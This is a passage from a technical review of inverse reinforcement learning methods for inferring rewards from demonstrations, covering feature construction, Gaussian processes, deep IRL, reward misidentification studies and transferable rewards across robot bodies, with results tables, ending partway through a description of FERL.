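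Levine and colleagues trained FIRL and several other methods on one stretch of a simulated highway, then tested the learned rewards on another. The "lawful" expert drives fast but not in the right lane, and the "outlaw" expert drives fast except near police cars. In the table, "wrong actions" is the share of actions that differ from the expert's, and "feature distance" is the distance between the learned policy's feature expectations and the expert's.

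| Method | Lawful: wrong actions | Lawful: feature distance | Lawful: average speed | Outlaw: wrong actions | Outlaw: feature distance | Outlaw: average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.0% | 0.000 | 2.410 | 0.0% | 0.000 | 2.375 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.314 | 24.2% | 0.027 | 2.376 |
| MMPBoost, started from one speed feature | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.410 | 24.8% | 0.073 | 2.538 |
| MMPBoost | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.068 | 26.7% | 0.090 | 1.056 |
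| Linear maximum margin planning | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.068 | 27.2% | 0.096 | 1.056 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.054 | 39.3% | 0.164 | 1.055 |
| Random | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.053 | 41.4% | 0.184 | 1.053 |

For the lawful driver, FIRL's policy chose the wrong action only about four percentage points less often than the policy from linear maximum margin planning. But the car with the linear reward drove a short distance and then slowed to a speed of 1, while FIRL's car drove nearly as fast as the expert.

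MMPBoost did no better than the linear method, because it can't discard irrelevant features and the highway task had many. Levine and colleagues also tried a version of MMPBoost that started from a single relevant feature, which indicates a speed of 1. The lawful car in this version matched the expert's average speed exactly, but in the videos it sometimes sped in the right lane. They suggest that MMPBoost misses rules like the right-lane speed limit because each of its classifiers compares only two paths, while FIRL takes every state into account.

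FIRL's inventors ran these tests, and results from other researchers are mixed. In *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments* (2013), FIRL was the best of the existing methods on one problem but failed completely to find a good policy on another.

Two properties of FIRL can make its rewards longer than necessary. First, it looks for scores that make every demonstrated action optimal, so if a driver brakes by mistake, the reward has to include something that makes braking optimal there. Second, every state belongs to exactly one leaf of the tree, so separate preferences can't be added together. Three independent yes-or-no preferences need only three features in a weighted sum, but a tree needs eight leaves to represent them.

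### Searching over lists of features

*Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2013) removed both restrictions. Its reward is a weighted sum of features, each a conjunction of components or their negations. A state can have several of these features at once.

In a highway test, Choi and Kim supplied 31 yes-or-no components: four for the car's speed, three for its lane and 24 for its distance from four kinds of vehicle. A conjunction can include each component, include its negation, or leave it out, so there are 3³¹ possible conjunctions, or more than 600 trillion.

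To favour short lists, Choi and Kim use a probability distribution called the Indian buffet process, in which customers choose dishes one after another. Here the customers are components and the dishes are conjunctions. The first component joins a random number of conjunctions, with an average of α. The m-th component joins each existing conjunction with probability n/m, where n is the number of earlier components in it, and also starts α/m new conjunctions on average. With M components, the expected number of conjunctions is therefore

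α(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M),

which is about 4 for α = 1 and M = 31. This is only a starting expectation, and the list can grow if the demonstrations require it.

To allow for mistakes, Choi and Kim assume that the expert chooses better actions more often, with a probability proportional to exp(ηQ(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the value of the action and η measures the expert's reliability. If a driver brakes by mistake, this makes a simple reward slightly less probable but does not rule it out.

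The program searches by making small changes to a list. It may add a component to a conjunction, negate one, propose a new conjunction or adjust a weight. It accepts or rejects each change at random, with odds that favour lists that are short and explain the demonstrations well. After many changes, the lists it has visited form a sample of plausible rewards. The search is slow because the program must plan again to find Q each time it changes the reward.

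Choi and Kim applied the method to 500 trips by ten San Francisco taxis, on a network of 20,531 road segments. The components described the type of road, its speed limit, its number of lanes, whether it was one-way, and the angle of each turn. The program constructed nine features. Five of them can apply on a one-way highway with a speed limit above 40 mph:

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Hard left turn | −2.40 |
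| Highway, and not a secondary street, not below 20 mph, not a soft right turn, and not straight on | −1.98 |
| Speed limit above 40 mph | −1.38 |
| Highway | −0.27 |
| Not straight on | −0.24 |

The second feature is simpler than it looks. A highway is never a secondary street, and this one has a speed limit above 20 mph, so those two conditions add nothing here. The feature therefore covers any turn except a soft right, which drivers use to take an exit ramp. Going straight carries a penalty of 1.38 + 0.27 = 1.65 per segment, compared with 1.89 for a soft right and 3.87 for a soft left. A person can read this reward with some addition and some knowledge of roads.

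Choi and Kim attribute the penalties on fast roads to the trips being short, at an average of 2.27 miles. If they are right, the weights partly reflect trip length and may not suit drivers who cross the whole city.

The method predicted 86.3% of turns correctly, and its routes matched 48.7% of the distance driven. The closest comparison, Bayesian IRL with the components as its features, achieved 85.0% and 46.9%, so combining the components gave a modest improvement. The method's figures come from averaging the reward over all the sampled lists, which nobody could read. The most probable list alone, which contains the nine features, did almost as well, with 86.2% and 48.4%.

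### Learning which features matter

A year after FIRL, Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, took a different approach and gave up explicit formulas. Their method, GPIRL, predicts the reward of a state from the rewards of similar states. A function called the kernel measures how similar two states are. If x and y are the lists of their feature values, the basic kernel is

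k(x, y) = β exp(−½[Λ₁(x₁ − y₁)² + Λ₂(x₂ − y₂)² + …]),

where β sets how widely rewards vary and each Λ is a learned weight that is never negative. If k is close to β, the two states must have nearly the same reward. If it is close to zero, the reward of one says almost nothing about the reward of the other.

Suppose the features in the room with the laptop are the distances to the laptop and to the window, with weights of 1 and 0. For two cells at distances 1 and 3 from the laptop, k is β exp(−2), or about 0.14β, so their rewards can differ a lot. A feature with a weight of zero has no effect on the reward, so two cells at the same distance from the laptop have the same reward, no matter how far each is from the window.

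The program takes the states in the demonstrations and some random others as reference states. It then fits their rewards and the weights Λ together, looking for values that make the demonstrations probable under maximum entropy IRL and also form a simple pattern under the kernel. A penalty pushes the weights of irrelevant features towards zero. In a new environment, the program compares each state with the reference states and predicts its reward from theirs.

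Levine and colleagues tested whether GPIRL could ignore irrelevant features in *objectworld*, a 32 by 32 grid of cells with randomly placed objects. Each object has an inner and an outer colour. A cell's reward is positive if it is within three cells of outer colour 1 and within two cells of outer colour 2, negative if it meets only the first condition, and zero otherwise. The features are the distances to the nearest object with each inner or outer colour, so 12 colours give 24 distances, of which only two determine the reward. The demonstrations were eight steps long, and 30% of moves went in a random direction. After learning a reward in one grid, the researchers measured the expected value difference there and in four new grids with the same colours but different object positions. They repeated each trial eight times.

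With 16 or more demonstrations, GPIRL's rewards consistently performed as well as the true reward, and kept performing well as the number of colours rose to 12. Maximum entropy IRL did worse because the true reward is not a weighted sum of the features. FIRL also did worse, probably because the expert sometimes made mistakes. FIRL learned a complicated reward under which those mistakes would have been optimal.

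Levine and colleagues also simulated a driver who goes as fast as possible but, near a police vehicle, never exceeds twice the speed of traffic. With yes-or-no features, GPIRL was only slightly better than the older methods on the highways used for training, but much better on new ones. The researchers conclude that the older methods had learned reasonable rewards from the wrong features, an error that was hard to see on the training highways. They acknowledge choosing tasks that are difficult for linear rewards. They expect maximum entropy IRL to do about as well as GPIRL when the designer already has features whose weighted sum gives the true reward.

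The weights Λ show which features matter but not how they affect the reward. A large weight on the distance to the nearest police car could mean that the driver avoids the police or follows them. To find out which, a person would have to examine the predicted rewards at different distances. The weights also depend on the units, so measuring a distance in feet instead of metres would make its weight about 11 times smaller.

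Choi and Kim tested their own method in a similar objectworld, with a reward of 1 in the good cells and −2 in the bad ones. FIRL needed 21 features, while their method found four. Two of the four were exactly the conditions for the good and bad cells. The other two involve colour 3, which has no effect on the true reward. Near colour 3, the learned penalty for bad cells is about 2.2 times the bonus for good cells, both measured relative to neutral cells. Elsewhere it is only 1.3 times, although the true ratio is 2 everywhere. Still, the list is short enough that a person could notice colour 3 and question whether it belongs.

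Choi and Kim's method achieved this readability with little loss in performance. In objectworld, it did about as well as GPIRL when the expert was optimal, and better when the expert acted at random a fifth of the time. On the simulated highway, it did slightly worse.

### Generating the components automatically

In the methods so far, someone still has to write the component features. *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki, 2024) generates them from the state variables. The candidates are the variables, their squares and the products of every pair. A cart that balances a pole has four variables (the position and speed of the cart, and the angle and rotation speed of the pole), which give 14 candidates. A policy that matches the expert's averages for all 14 also matches the mean and covariance of the expert's states.

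To choose among the candidates, the program uses the maximum entropy IRL assumption that trajectories with higher reward are more probable. A feature that belongs in the reward should therefore tend to rise or fall with the logarithm of a trajectory's probability. The program estimates these probabilities from how often the demonstrations visit the states in each trajectory. It then keeps the candidates that correlate most strongly with the estimates and fits their weights by maximum entropy IRL. The selection is fast because the program examines candidates one at a time instead of trying combinations.

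The researchers tested the method on three simulated tasks: swinging a pendulum upright, balancing a pole on a cart, and swinging a two-part arm above a certain height. The table gives average scores under the true reward, and higher is better.

| Features | Pendulum | Pole on a cart | Two-part arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables only | −467.8 | 8.4 | −500.0 |
| Chosen by hand | −214.1 | 92.9 | −500.0 |
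| All candidates | −220.8 | 114.7 | −132.3 |
| Selected automatically | −216.8 | 454.9 | −134.6 |
| Benchmark policy trained on the true reward | −157.0 | 500.0 | −73.5 |

Automatic selection was the only approach that worked reasonably well on all three tasks. But the pole task was the only one where it did much better than using every candidate feature. Baimukashev and colleagues suspect that noise or spurious correlations in the full set hurt performance there. They also chose the hand-made features themselves, by trial and error, so another designer might have chosen better ones.

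Correlation can miss a feature that matters to the expert. If an expert kept the pole at the same angle in every trial, the angle could not correlate with anything because it would not vary between demonstrations. The researchers' second method, in *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection*, may reduce this problem by adding trajectories from a poorly trained policy and labeling them as improbable. The purpose was to reduce overfitting, but the extra trajectories also show how the angle varies when it is not controlled.

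The second method also allows products of three variables. The half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, has 17 state variables, which give 1,139 candidate features. The program kept 12. The resulting reward scored 5,514 on average, compared with 4,991 for features chosen by hand and 5,264 for adversarial IRL, whose reward network had 609 parameters. The expert scored 6,806. The advantage was larger for a two-legged walker, where the selected features scored 3,108, hand-made features 1,233 and adversarial IRL 1,856. Each method learned from 150 demonstrations, and the researchers note that adversarial methods need a lot of data to perform well.

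The half-cheetah's entire reward fits on two lines:

R = (1.59 − 0.03s₀ + 0.57s₁₁ − 0.06s₁₆ + 0.21s₀² + 0.21s₀s₁₁)s₈ + (0.31s₁ − 0.38s₂ − 0.83s₀s₂)s₆
− 1.24s₉² + 1.03s₁₀²s₅ + 0.57s₁s₃

The variable s₈ is forward speed, and every variable is measured in standard deviations from its average. When the other variables are at their averages, each extra standard deviation of speed adds 1.59 to the reward, which makes sense for a robot whose task is to run. But if s₁₁ is three standard deviations below its average, the coefficient of speed becomes 1.59 − 1.71 = −0.12, and running faster lowers the reward. The researchers explain a few of the terms but not others, such as 1.03s₁₀²s₅. The formula is short enough to print and check easily, but a person could not easily use it to predict how the robot will move.

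A person can still edit the formula without understanding all of it. When the researchers doubled the coefficient of s₈, the robot's average speed rose from 0.12 to 0.17, and when they halved the coefficient, the average fell to 0.09. Both changes were in the expected direction, though speeds varied widely within each setting.

### Where the components no longer apply

Levine and colleagues say that a reward built from FIRL's features can transfer to any new environment where the component features are well defined. The same condition limits all these methods. Every new objectworld grid contained the same colours, so the program could compute every distance. In a grid without colour 1, the distance to the nearest object of that colour would be undefined, and someone would have to decide what the reward should be in that case.

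A reward may no longer match the task after the environment changes, even if a program can still compute every component. Suppose the corridor's only state variable is x, the number of the robot's cell. The quadratic 10x − x² is highest at x = 5, so it explains why the robot goes to the charger there. If the charger moves to cell 1, the program can still compute the formula in every cell, but the robot will still go to cell 5. The two papers that select polynomials varied only the starting conditions of their tests, so their results do not show how such rewards perform after a change of layout or dynamics.

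A program also can't build a feature from measurements it doesn't have. The robot arm that carried coffee had features for its distance from the table and the laptop, and combining those would not reliably give its distance from the person.

The program also can't learn the effect of a component that never varied in training, such as "on a wet floor" in the dry corridor. FIRL gains nothing by testing that component in its tree, and the correlation method can't rank it. Choi and Kim's sampled lists could include it with many different weights, because the demonstrations are consistent with all of them. A cautious planner could use the disagreement among those weights as a warning, but averaging the rewards hides it.

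Gaussian processes also estimate how uncertain each prediction is, and Levine and colleagues suggest using this to avoid states that differ from all the reference states. That would help if a new environment had unusually large distances to a relevant object, but not with the wet floor if the penalty on unnecessary weights had set that feature's weight to zero. The kernel would then treat a wet cell as identical to a dry one, so the estimated uncertainty would be no higher for driving through the wet cell.

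## What happens when a neural network learns the features itself?

Even FIRL and GPIRL need someone to write the components, such as the distance to the nearest object of each colour. A neural network can start from data closer to raw sensor readings and learn its features and their weights together. This saves design work, but a network can fit the same demonstrations with many different rewards, some of which fail badly outside the training data.

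### From visit counts to features

Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept the probability model of maximum entropy IRL but replaced the weighted sum of features with a network. The network takes a description of a state, x(s), and outputs its reward, g(x(s)). Each round of training has five steps:

1. The network computes the reward of every state.
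2. A planning program works out how probable each action is under those rewards.
3. The program follows these probabilities through the known dynamics to get the expected number of visits to each state.
4. It subtracts the expected visits from the demonstrated ones.
5. It sends the differences back through the network and adjusts every parameter.

For a parameter θ anywhere in the network, the gradient is

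Σₛ (demonstrated visits to s − expected visits to s) × ∂g(x(s))/∂θ.

The difference in visits shows whether the reward of s should go up or down, and the derivative shows how θ affects that reward. If g is a weighted sum, the derivative with respect to a weight is the feature, so the formula becomes the difference in feature totals from the linear method. In a deeper network, the same differences in visits also change the features.

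Take the reward that no weighted sum of "near the laptop" and "the cup is full" could express, because only the combination is bad. A network with one hidden unit can express it:

r = w·h, where h = max(0, a·near + b·full − c).

With a = b = c = 1, h is 1 near the laptop with a full cup and 0 otherwise. Suppose w is −1, the model's expected number of visits to that state is 0.5, and the person never went there. Observed minus expected visits is then −0.5, so the gradient for w is −0.5, which makes the penalty stronger. The gradient is +0.5 for a and b, and −0.5 for c. The unit is off in all other states, so they contribute nothing to this step. After a step of size 0.1, h rises to 1.15 in the bad state, but it also rises to 0.1 near the laptop with an empty cup, a harmless state.

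If some demonstrations pass the laptop with an empty cup, the model will predict too few such visits, and the gradient will push the parameters back. But if the cup was full in every demonstration, nothing in the data corrects the error, and the learned feature may represent little more than "near the laptop".

### Hand-made inputs and raw inputs

Wulfmeier and colleagues first gave their network the same hand-made distances that GPIRL uses in objectworld. In the demonstrations, 30% of the actions were random. GPIRL needed fewer demonstrations to learn a good reward, but the network matched it as the number grew, both on the training maps and on new ones. Linear maximum entropy IRL could not represent the reward well. With more irrelevant colours, the network overfitted slightly more than GPIRL. The network's main advantage was speed, since GPIRL has to compare each state with all its reference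 states, while the time the network needs does not depend on the number of demonstrations.

The researchers also designed a harder test, Binaryworld, in which every cell is randomly red or blue. The input for each cell is the colours of the nine cells in the 3 by 3 block around it. The reward is positive if exactly four of the nine are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. Changing one cell from red to blue can therefore change the reward from positive to negative, which conflicts with GPIRL's assumption that similar inputs have similar rewards. Conjunctions don't suit the task either. Of the 512 possible patterns, 126 have exactly four blue cells and 126 have exactly five, so a list of them would have 252 entries. The network clearly outperformed GPIRL, Choi and Kim's method and the linear method. However, a designer who thought of counting the blue cells could have made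 the linear method sufficient with two features, "exactly four blue" and "exactly five blue".

In these tests, the inputs already contained the relevant spatial information. To see whether the network could find it, the researchers then described each cell only by its own contents and added two convolutional layers, each of which applies the same learned formula to every 3 by 3 block. Together, the layers let a cell's reward depend on the 5 by 5 block around it. That block is large enough for the rule in Binaryworld but not quite large enough for the one in objectworld, where an object three cells away can matter.

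The network needed more demonstrations than it did with the hand-made inputs, but its performance approached the same level as the number increased. It could not have done better, because the researchers had calculated the true rewards from the hand-made inputs. They expect learned features to be more useful when hand-made ones discard information, for example when someone reduces a camera image to a few measurements.

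### Learning a cost on a real robot

The planning steps require known dynamics, and nobody can write down the dynamics of almonds falling out of a cup. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, replaced the calculation with trials on the robot. They use a cost c, which is the reward with its sign reversed, so a movement τ has probability exp(−c(τ))/Z. Z adds up exp(−c) over all possible movements, and they estimate it from M movements that the robot has tried:

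Z ≈ (1/M) Σⱼ exp(−c(τⱼ)) / q(τⱼ).

Here q(τⱼ) is the probability that the robot produces movement τⱼ. Without the division by q, a movement that the robot tries ten times as often would count ten times as much.

The estimate is poor if the robot never tries a movement with a low cost, so the program improves the robot's policy while it learns the cost. In each round, the robot makes a few attempts (five in the simulated tests), and the program adds them to its pool. The program then adjusts the network to give the demonstrations a lower cost relative to the weighted attempts. It also fits simple local models of the dynamics to the latest attempts and uses them to improve the policy slightly. Unlike most earlier IRL algorithms, the program doesn't have to solve a complete planning problem for each guessed cost.

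In the simulated tasks, the hidden layers produced 20 or 100 features, and the networks had between 3,000 and 16,000 parameters. A network that large can fit a few dozen demonstrations in many ways, so Finn and colleagues added two penalties. One discourages sudden changes in how fast the cost rises or falls during a movement. The other discourages the cost from rising much during a demonstration, on the assumption that a person putting away a plate gets steadily closer to finishing. The designer no longer writes the features but still has to build some knowledge of the task into the program.

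People taught a real robot two tasks by guiding its arm 25 to 30 times for each. In one task, the robot had to place a plate gently in a slot of a dish rack. With a cost function that the researchers wrote by hand, the robot moved so aggressively that it cracked a plate. With the learned cost function, it succeeded every time, even with a new policy trained for a different slot position.

The other task was pouring almonds into a cup that the robot could locate only through its camera. With the cup in a new position, the robot succeeded in 84.7% of attempts when the program kept learning the cost while the robot practised there. It succeeded in 34% when the program learned the cost once and then used it to train a new policy. It never succeeded with a linear cost on the same inputs.

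Finn and colleagues conclude that, for complex skills, the learned cost functions tend to explain the demonstrations only locally, and they suggest keeping the policy and discarding the cost function. This can train a robot, but it defeats the main purpose of inferring a reward, since the program needs the original demonstrations again whenever the cup moves. They also failed to learn a cost function directly from camera pixels, because too many cost functions fitted the data. They succeeded when they used visual features that another network had already extracted from the images.

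### Accurate rewards that produce bad behaviour

A large network that takes both states and actions as input rules out very few rewards, unlike a short list of features or AIRL's state-only network. It can fit the data using potential-shaping terms or spurious correlations.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses the term "reward confusion" for a learned reward that depends on spurious correlations. It compares this with a known problem in CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always on the right during training. Agents confused running to the right with getting the coin.

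Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied the problem in learned rewards. Their data were preferences, not demonstrations. Each item states which of two recorded movements, A or B, is better, and the network fits the model

P(B preferred to A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

This has the same form as the maximum entropy model with only two routes to choose from.

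The researchers trained an expert policy on a known reward, then made it act at random between 0% and 100% of the time to get movements of varying quality. They paired these movements and used the known reward to label the better one in each pair. A network with two hidden layers learned a reward from these pairs, and they checked it on 1,770 pairs made from new movements. They then trained a robot on the learned reward and measured how often it succeeded at the real task. The simulated tasks were reaching for a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm.

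| Task | Accuracy on new pairs (largest training set) | Success, 780 training pairs | Success, 7,140 pairs | Success, 52,326 pairs | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 4.0% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 5.7% | 43.7% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The robot's training did not cause its bad behaviour. With the largest training set, each learned reward gave that behaviour a higher score than the behaviour of a robot trained on the true reward. In the reaching task, for example, the bad behaviour scored 45.0 and the other scored 3.4.

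The robot in the reaching task folded its arm and spun. Speed was slightly positively correlated with reward in the training data, so the network had learned a small bonus for speed. The bonus hardly affected comparisons between the recorded movements, but a robot could collect a very large total reward by spinning much faster than in any recording. When the researchers removed the inputs that had no influence on the true reward, such as joint angles and speeds, performance improved drastically.

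The same remedy did not help with feeding, where the network misused a relevant input. The spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front, so the signed distance between them worked almost as well as the absolute distance. But the signed distance gives a spoon behind the person's head an even better score than one at the mouth. Similarly, the quadratic reward in the corridor depends on a sensible variable but still sends the robot to the wrong place when the charger moves.

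Tien and colleagues found the clearest case for a hand-made feature in the scratching task. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right place, has moved far enough since the last contact, and doesn't press too hard. The network's inputs included all the measurements needed to compute this, but neither more data nor a larger network produced a robot that could scratch. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added one input, "scratched", which indicates whether all three conditions hold.

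A missing input can be just as damaging. When the network could not observe the food in the feeding task, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. It succeeded 4.0% of the time, compared with 97.3% when the network could observe the food.

Larger networks did not reliably help. In one comparison, the larger of two networks matched the true reward more closely on the training movements but less closely in the states the robot visited later. Accuracy on held-out pairs also predicted behaviour poorly. When the simulated person made mistakes in stating preferences, some rewards with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%.

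The simulated half-cheetah was a partial exception. With 7,140 or more pairs, the learned reward roughly matched the true one on which policy was better. Tien and colleagues explain that the true reward there depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the inputs.

These results do not apply directly to IRL. In maximum entropy IRL, if a learned reward made the robot spin, its expected visits to spinning states would exceed those in the demonstrations, and the next update would lower the reward for those states. Tien and colleagues fixed the reward before training the robot in their main experiments, so no such correction could occur. They also tried a similar process, repeatedly collecting new preferences about the robot's latest movements and updating the reward, but behaviour remained poor after 50 rounds. IRL can correct itself in this way only where it has demonstrations,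 so a robot that optimises a finished reward in a new environment is in much the same position as the robots in these experiments.

### Features that several robots share

One response is to train the network on several environments and make it keep what they have in common. *XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) does this using videos in which different robot bodies perform the same task. The network turns each video frame into a list of numbers. Training takes a frame from one video, finds the most similar frame in a video of another body, and then finds the frame in the first video most similar to that one. If the network has captured how far the task has progressed, this search returns to the frame it started from, even when one body works much faster than the other. The reward increases as the current frame's numbers get closer to those of a finished task. Robots whose bodies were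 not in the training videos learned significantly better from this reward than from the other learned rewards in the comparison. The method suits tasks with a recognisable end state, such as clearing a table, better than tasks without one, such as running.

Gui and Doshi (2025), in *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States*, apply a similar idea to changes in dynamics. Their method, TraIRL, learns from simulated robots that have different legs disabled. The robots' legs move differently, but when they run well, their torsos move in much the same way. A reward that depends on the torso might therefore work for all of them.

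TraIRL trains several networks together. An encoder shared by all the training robots compresses each state into a short list of numbers (10 for the half-cheetah, which has 17 state variables). Each training robot has its own decoder, which reconstructs the original state from the list. The decoders can store what is specific to each robot, so the encoder can represent mainly what the robots have in common. Another network learns to distinguish the expert's compressed states from the learner's, and its training also shapes the encoder. A small reward network scores the compressed states so that a policy trained on its scores visits the same compressed states as the expert.

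Gui and Doshi trained TraIRL on 50 expert runs by a half-cheetah robot with a disabled rear leg and 50 by one with a disabled front leg. They then used the learned reward to train a half-cheetah with no disabled legs. It scored 5,835, compared with 4,513 for the best competing method and 6,420 for an expert. When they left out the decoders, the robots with disabled legs still scored about 4,100, but the one without scored only 1,084.

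Having two training environments mattered a lot. In a separate test, a reward learned only from robots with a disabled rear leg scored 533 on a robot with a disabled front leg, compared with 5,319 for a reward learned from that robot's own expert. Rewards learned in a single environment also transferred poorly in Villin and colleagues' tests.

Training in two environments is not enough if both omit something that the new one requires. In another experiment, Gui and Doshi trained TraIRL on four-legged ants whose leg 0 was always disabled, then tested it on an ant that could move only leg 0. It scored 152, compared with 1,655 for an expert. As with the wet floor in the corridor, the training data had no examples of the relevant behavior, in this case using leg 0 well. One expert run from the new ant raised the score to 1,397. TraIRL's theoretical guarantee excludes such cases by assuming that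 experts in the old and new environments have similar compressed states, but a user who has no expert in the new environment can't check that assumption.

Choosing settings causes a similar difficulty. TraIRL's training includes a penalty with an adjustable strength. The training robots, half-cheetahs with disabled legs, did better at a strength of 1 than at 10, but the new robot scored 3,228 at a strength of 1 and 5,835 at 10. A user who tuned the penalty on the training robots would therefore have chosen the worse setting for transfer.

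TraIRL's learned reward was also not enough on its own when the goal changed. Gui and Doshi learned a reward from a robot arm that feeds a person, and used it to train the arm to scratch an itch. The score was −20.1 with the learned reward alone and −3.8 after they added a hand-written bonus for reaching the itch, compared with −1.2 for an expert. The bonus is a hand-made feature for the part of the task that the network could not have learned from feeding.

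To find out what the encoder had learned, the researchers changed one state variable at a time and measured how much the compressed state changed. Forward speed had the largest effect in both the ant and the half-cheetah. It is also the most prominent variable in the two-line polynomial reward for the half-cheetah, which anyone can read and check. The test measures only how strongly the encoder responds to speed. A person would still have to examine the reward network to find out whether it favours going faster.

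### Separate encoders for the body and the goal

TraIRL compresses everything into one list, so information about the robot's body can become mixed with information about its goal. *ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) separates the two. Suppose the demonstrations show one half-cheetah running forward with only its front leg working, and another walking forward with only its back leg working. The program then has to train a robot to walk forward with only its front leg working. The demonstrations include that body and that goal, but never together.

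ConTraIRL uses a dynamics encoder to turn a state s and a dynamics label d into a vector Φ_d(s, d), and a goal encoder to turn s and a goal label g into a vector Φ_g(s, g). Both vectors have norm at most 1. Each state also has a phase label ψ, which indicates how far the behaviour has progressed, for example from standing through walking to running.

Training uses two contrastive losses, which pull some pairs of vectors together and push others apart. The *matching loss* compares two expert states with vectors zᵢ and zⱼ. It equals

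1 − zᵢ·zⱼ if the vectors should match, and max(0, zᵢ·zⱼ − ε) if they should not,

where ε is a small margin. For the dynamics encoder, two vectors should match if the states have the same dynamics and the same phase, even if the goals differ. For the goal encoder, they should match if the goal and phase are the same, even if the dynamics differ. Ideally, each encoder then ignores the other's label.

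The *separation loss* compares two expert states, i and j, with several states k that the robot visited during training. All have the same phase and the same label for the encoder in question. The loss is

−log [ exp(zᵢ·zⱼ/τ) / (exp(zᵢ·zⱼ/τ) + Σₖ exp(zᵢ·zₖ/τ)) ],

where τ is a small constant. The loss is low when the expert's vectors resemble each other more than they resemble the robot's. The encoders thus learn to tell the robot from the expert, while the robot learns to make its vectors resemble the expert's.

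Let m_d(ψ) be the average dynamics vector of experts with dynamics d in phase ψ, and m_g(ψ) the average goal vector of experts with goal g. The reward is the sum of two dot products:

R(s) = Φ_d(s, d)·m_d(ψ) + Φ_g(s, g)·m_g(ψ).

Each product lies between −1 and 1 and measures how closely the robot's state resembles an expert's at the same stage. For the front-legged walker, the program can take the dynamics average from experts that run on the front leg and the goal average from experts that walk forward on other legs.

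Gui and colleagues tested this on four simulated robots with new combinations of dynamics and goals. The table gives the true reward as a percentage of the expert's. Successor feature matching matches the robot's expected features to the expert's, and PCIL is an earlier contrastive method with a single encoder.

| Method | Ant | Half-cheetah | Walker | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraIRL | 57% | 55% | 51% | 50% |
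| Successor feature matching | 88% | 90% | 89% | 90% |
| PCIL | 89% | 92% | 91% | 88% |
| ConTraIRL with a single encoder | 27% | 59% | 58% | – |
| ConTraIRL | 93% | 95% | 96% | 97% |

Splitting the encoder made a large difference to ConTraIRL, but a good result on these tests does not require separate encoders. PCIL, which has no split, came within nine percentage points of ConTraIRL on every robot. When the goal stayed the same and only the dynamics changed, TraIRL and ConTraIRL both reached between 96% and 98%.

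ConTraIRL's advantage was larger in a simulation of a robot arm that feeds a person, gives them a drink or scratches an itch while avoiding a pillar. It succeeded in 62% of attempts with new combinations, compared with 31% for successor feature matching and 25% for PCIL. The "dynamics" here were ten positions of the pillar, which amounts to a change of layout.

### What people still have to supply

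All the methods in the table also received a fifth of the states from one expert run in each new combination. On the half-cheetah, ConTraIRL's score fell from 95% to 53% with a tenth of the states, 27% with a twentieth and 4% with none. The other methods did no better with none. The program also practises in the new environment while the encoders are still learning, so ConTraIRL doesn't produce a finished reward that a robot can optimise in a new combination. Guided cost learning can also keep learning in a new situation, but it reuses the original demonstrations and needs no new expert data.

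People also have to label the dynamics and goal of every run. The dynamics labels may be fairly easy to obtain. Gui and colleagues grouped unlabelled runs by their joint measurements and identified the dynamics correctly 95.6% of the time, though they had to know in advance which dynamics were possible.

The phase labels take more design work. For each robot, the researchers wrote rules that divide the behaviour into 20 stages, using quantities such as joint positions, speeds, accelerations and elapsed time. The rules vary with the dynamics, because a robot with three disabled legs moves differently from a healthy one at the same stage. These rules are in effect hand-made features, and the reward depends on them. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that comparable phases may be hard to define for behaviour that repeats or varies in length.

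The two named parts make the reward somewhat easier to read. If a state scores 0.9 for dynamics and 0.1 for the goal, an engineer might guess that the robot is moving as an expert with that body would, but towards the wrong goal. That guess relies on each part measuring only what it is named for. To check this, the researchers trained small networks to predict the labels from the vectors. The networks predicted the goal from the dynamics vector 43.6% of the time (chance is 25%) and the dynamics from the goal vector 34.5% of the time (chance is 20%). They also predicted each vector's own label at least 94.8% of the time, but this is weak evidence that the names fit, because each encoder receives its own label as an input.

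The individual numbers within each part have no names. For the half-cheetah, the dynamics vectors have four entries and the goal vectors two. With three kinds of dynamics, four goals and 20 phases, the expert averages alone contain 400 numbers, and a person would also have to understand the encoders to know which states come close to those averages. An engineer could use a low goal score to decide where to start looking for a fault, but not to tell whether the robot is too slow, facing the wrong way or about to fall over.

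## Can people teach a system which features matter?

The labels for ConTraIRL recorded which body and which goal each run showed, but not which measurements mattered. Demonstrations are a poor source of that information because the program has to infer both what the person cares about and how much. If a person carries a cup around a laptop, a dislike of passing over laptops would explain the path, but so would a preference for curved paths. Researchers have therefore tried having people teach the features first, then give a few demonstrations, corrections or comparisons to set the weights.

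### Moving the robot along a feature

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, introduced a kind of teaching called the *feature trace*. A person guides the robot from a state where a feature is strong to a state where it is weak, and tries not to let the feature rise along the way. To teach closeness to a laptop, the person holds the arm over the laptop and moves it outwards until the distance seems safe. The method, known as FERL, has four steps:

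1. A person pushes the moving robot, and the robot finds that its existing features explain the push badly.
2. The robot pauses, and the person gives it about ten traces of the missing feature.
3. The program fits a small neural network φ whose output falls along every trace.
4. The program adds φ to the list of features with a weight of zero, then goes back to the original push and uses it to update the weight.

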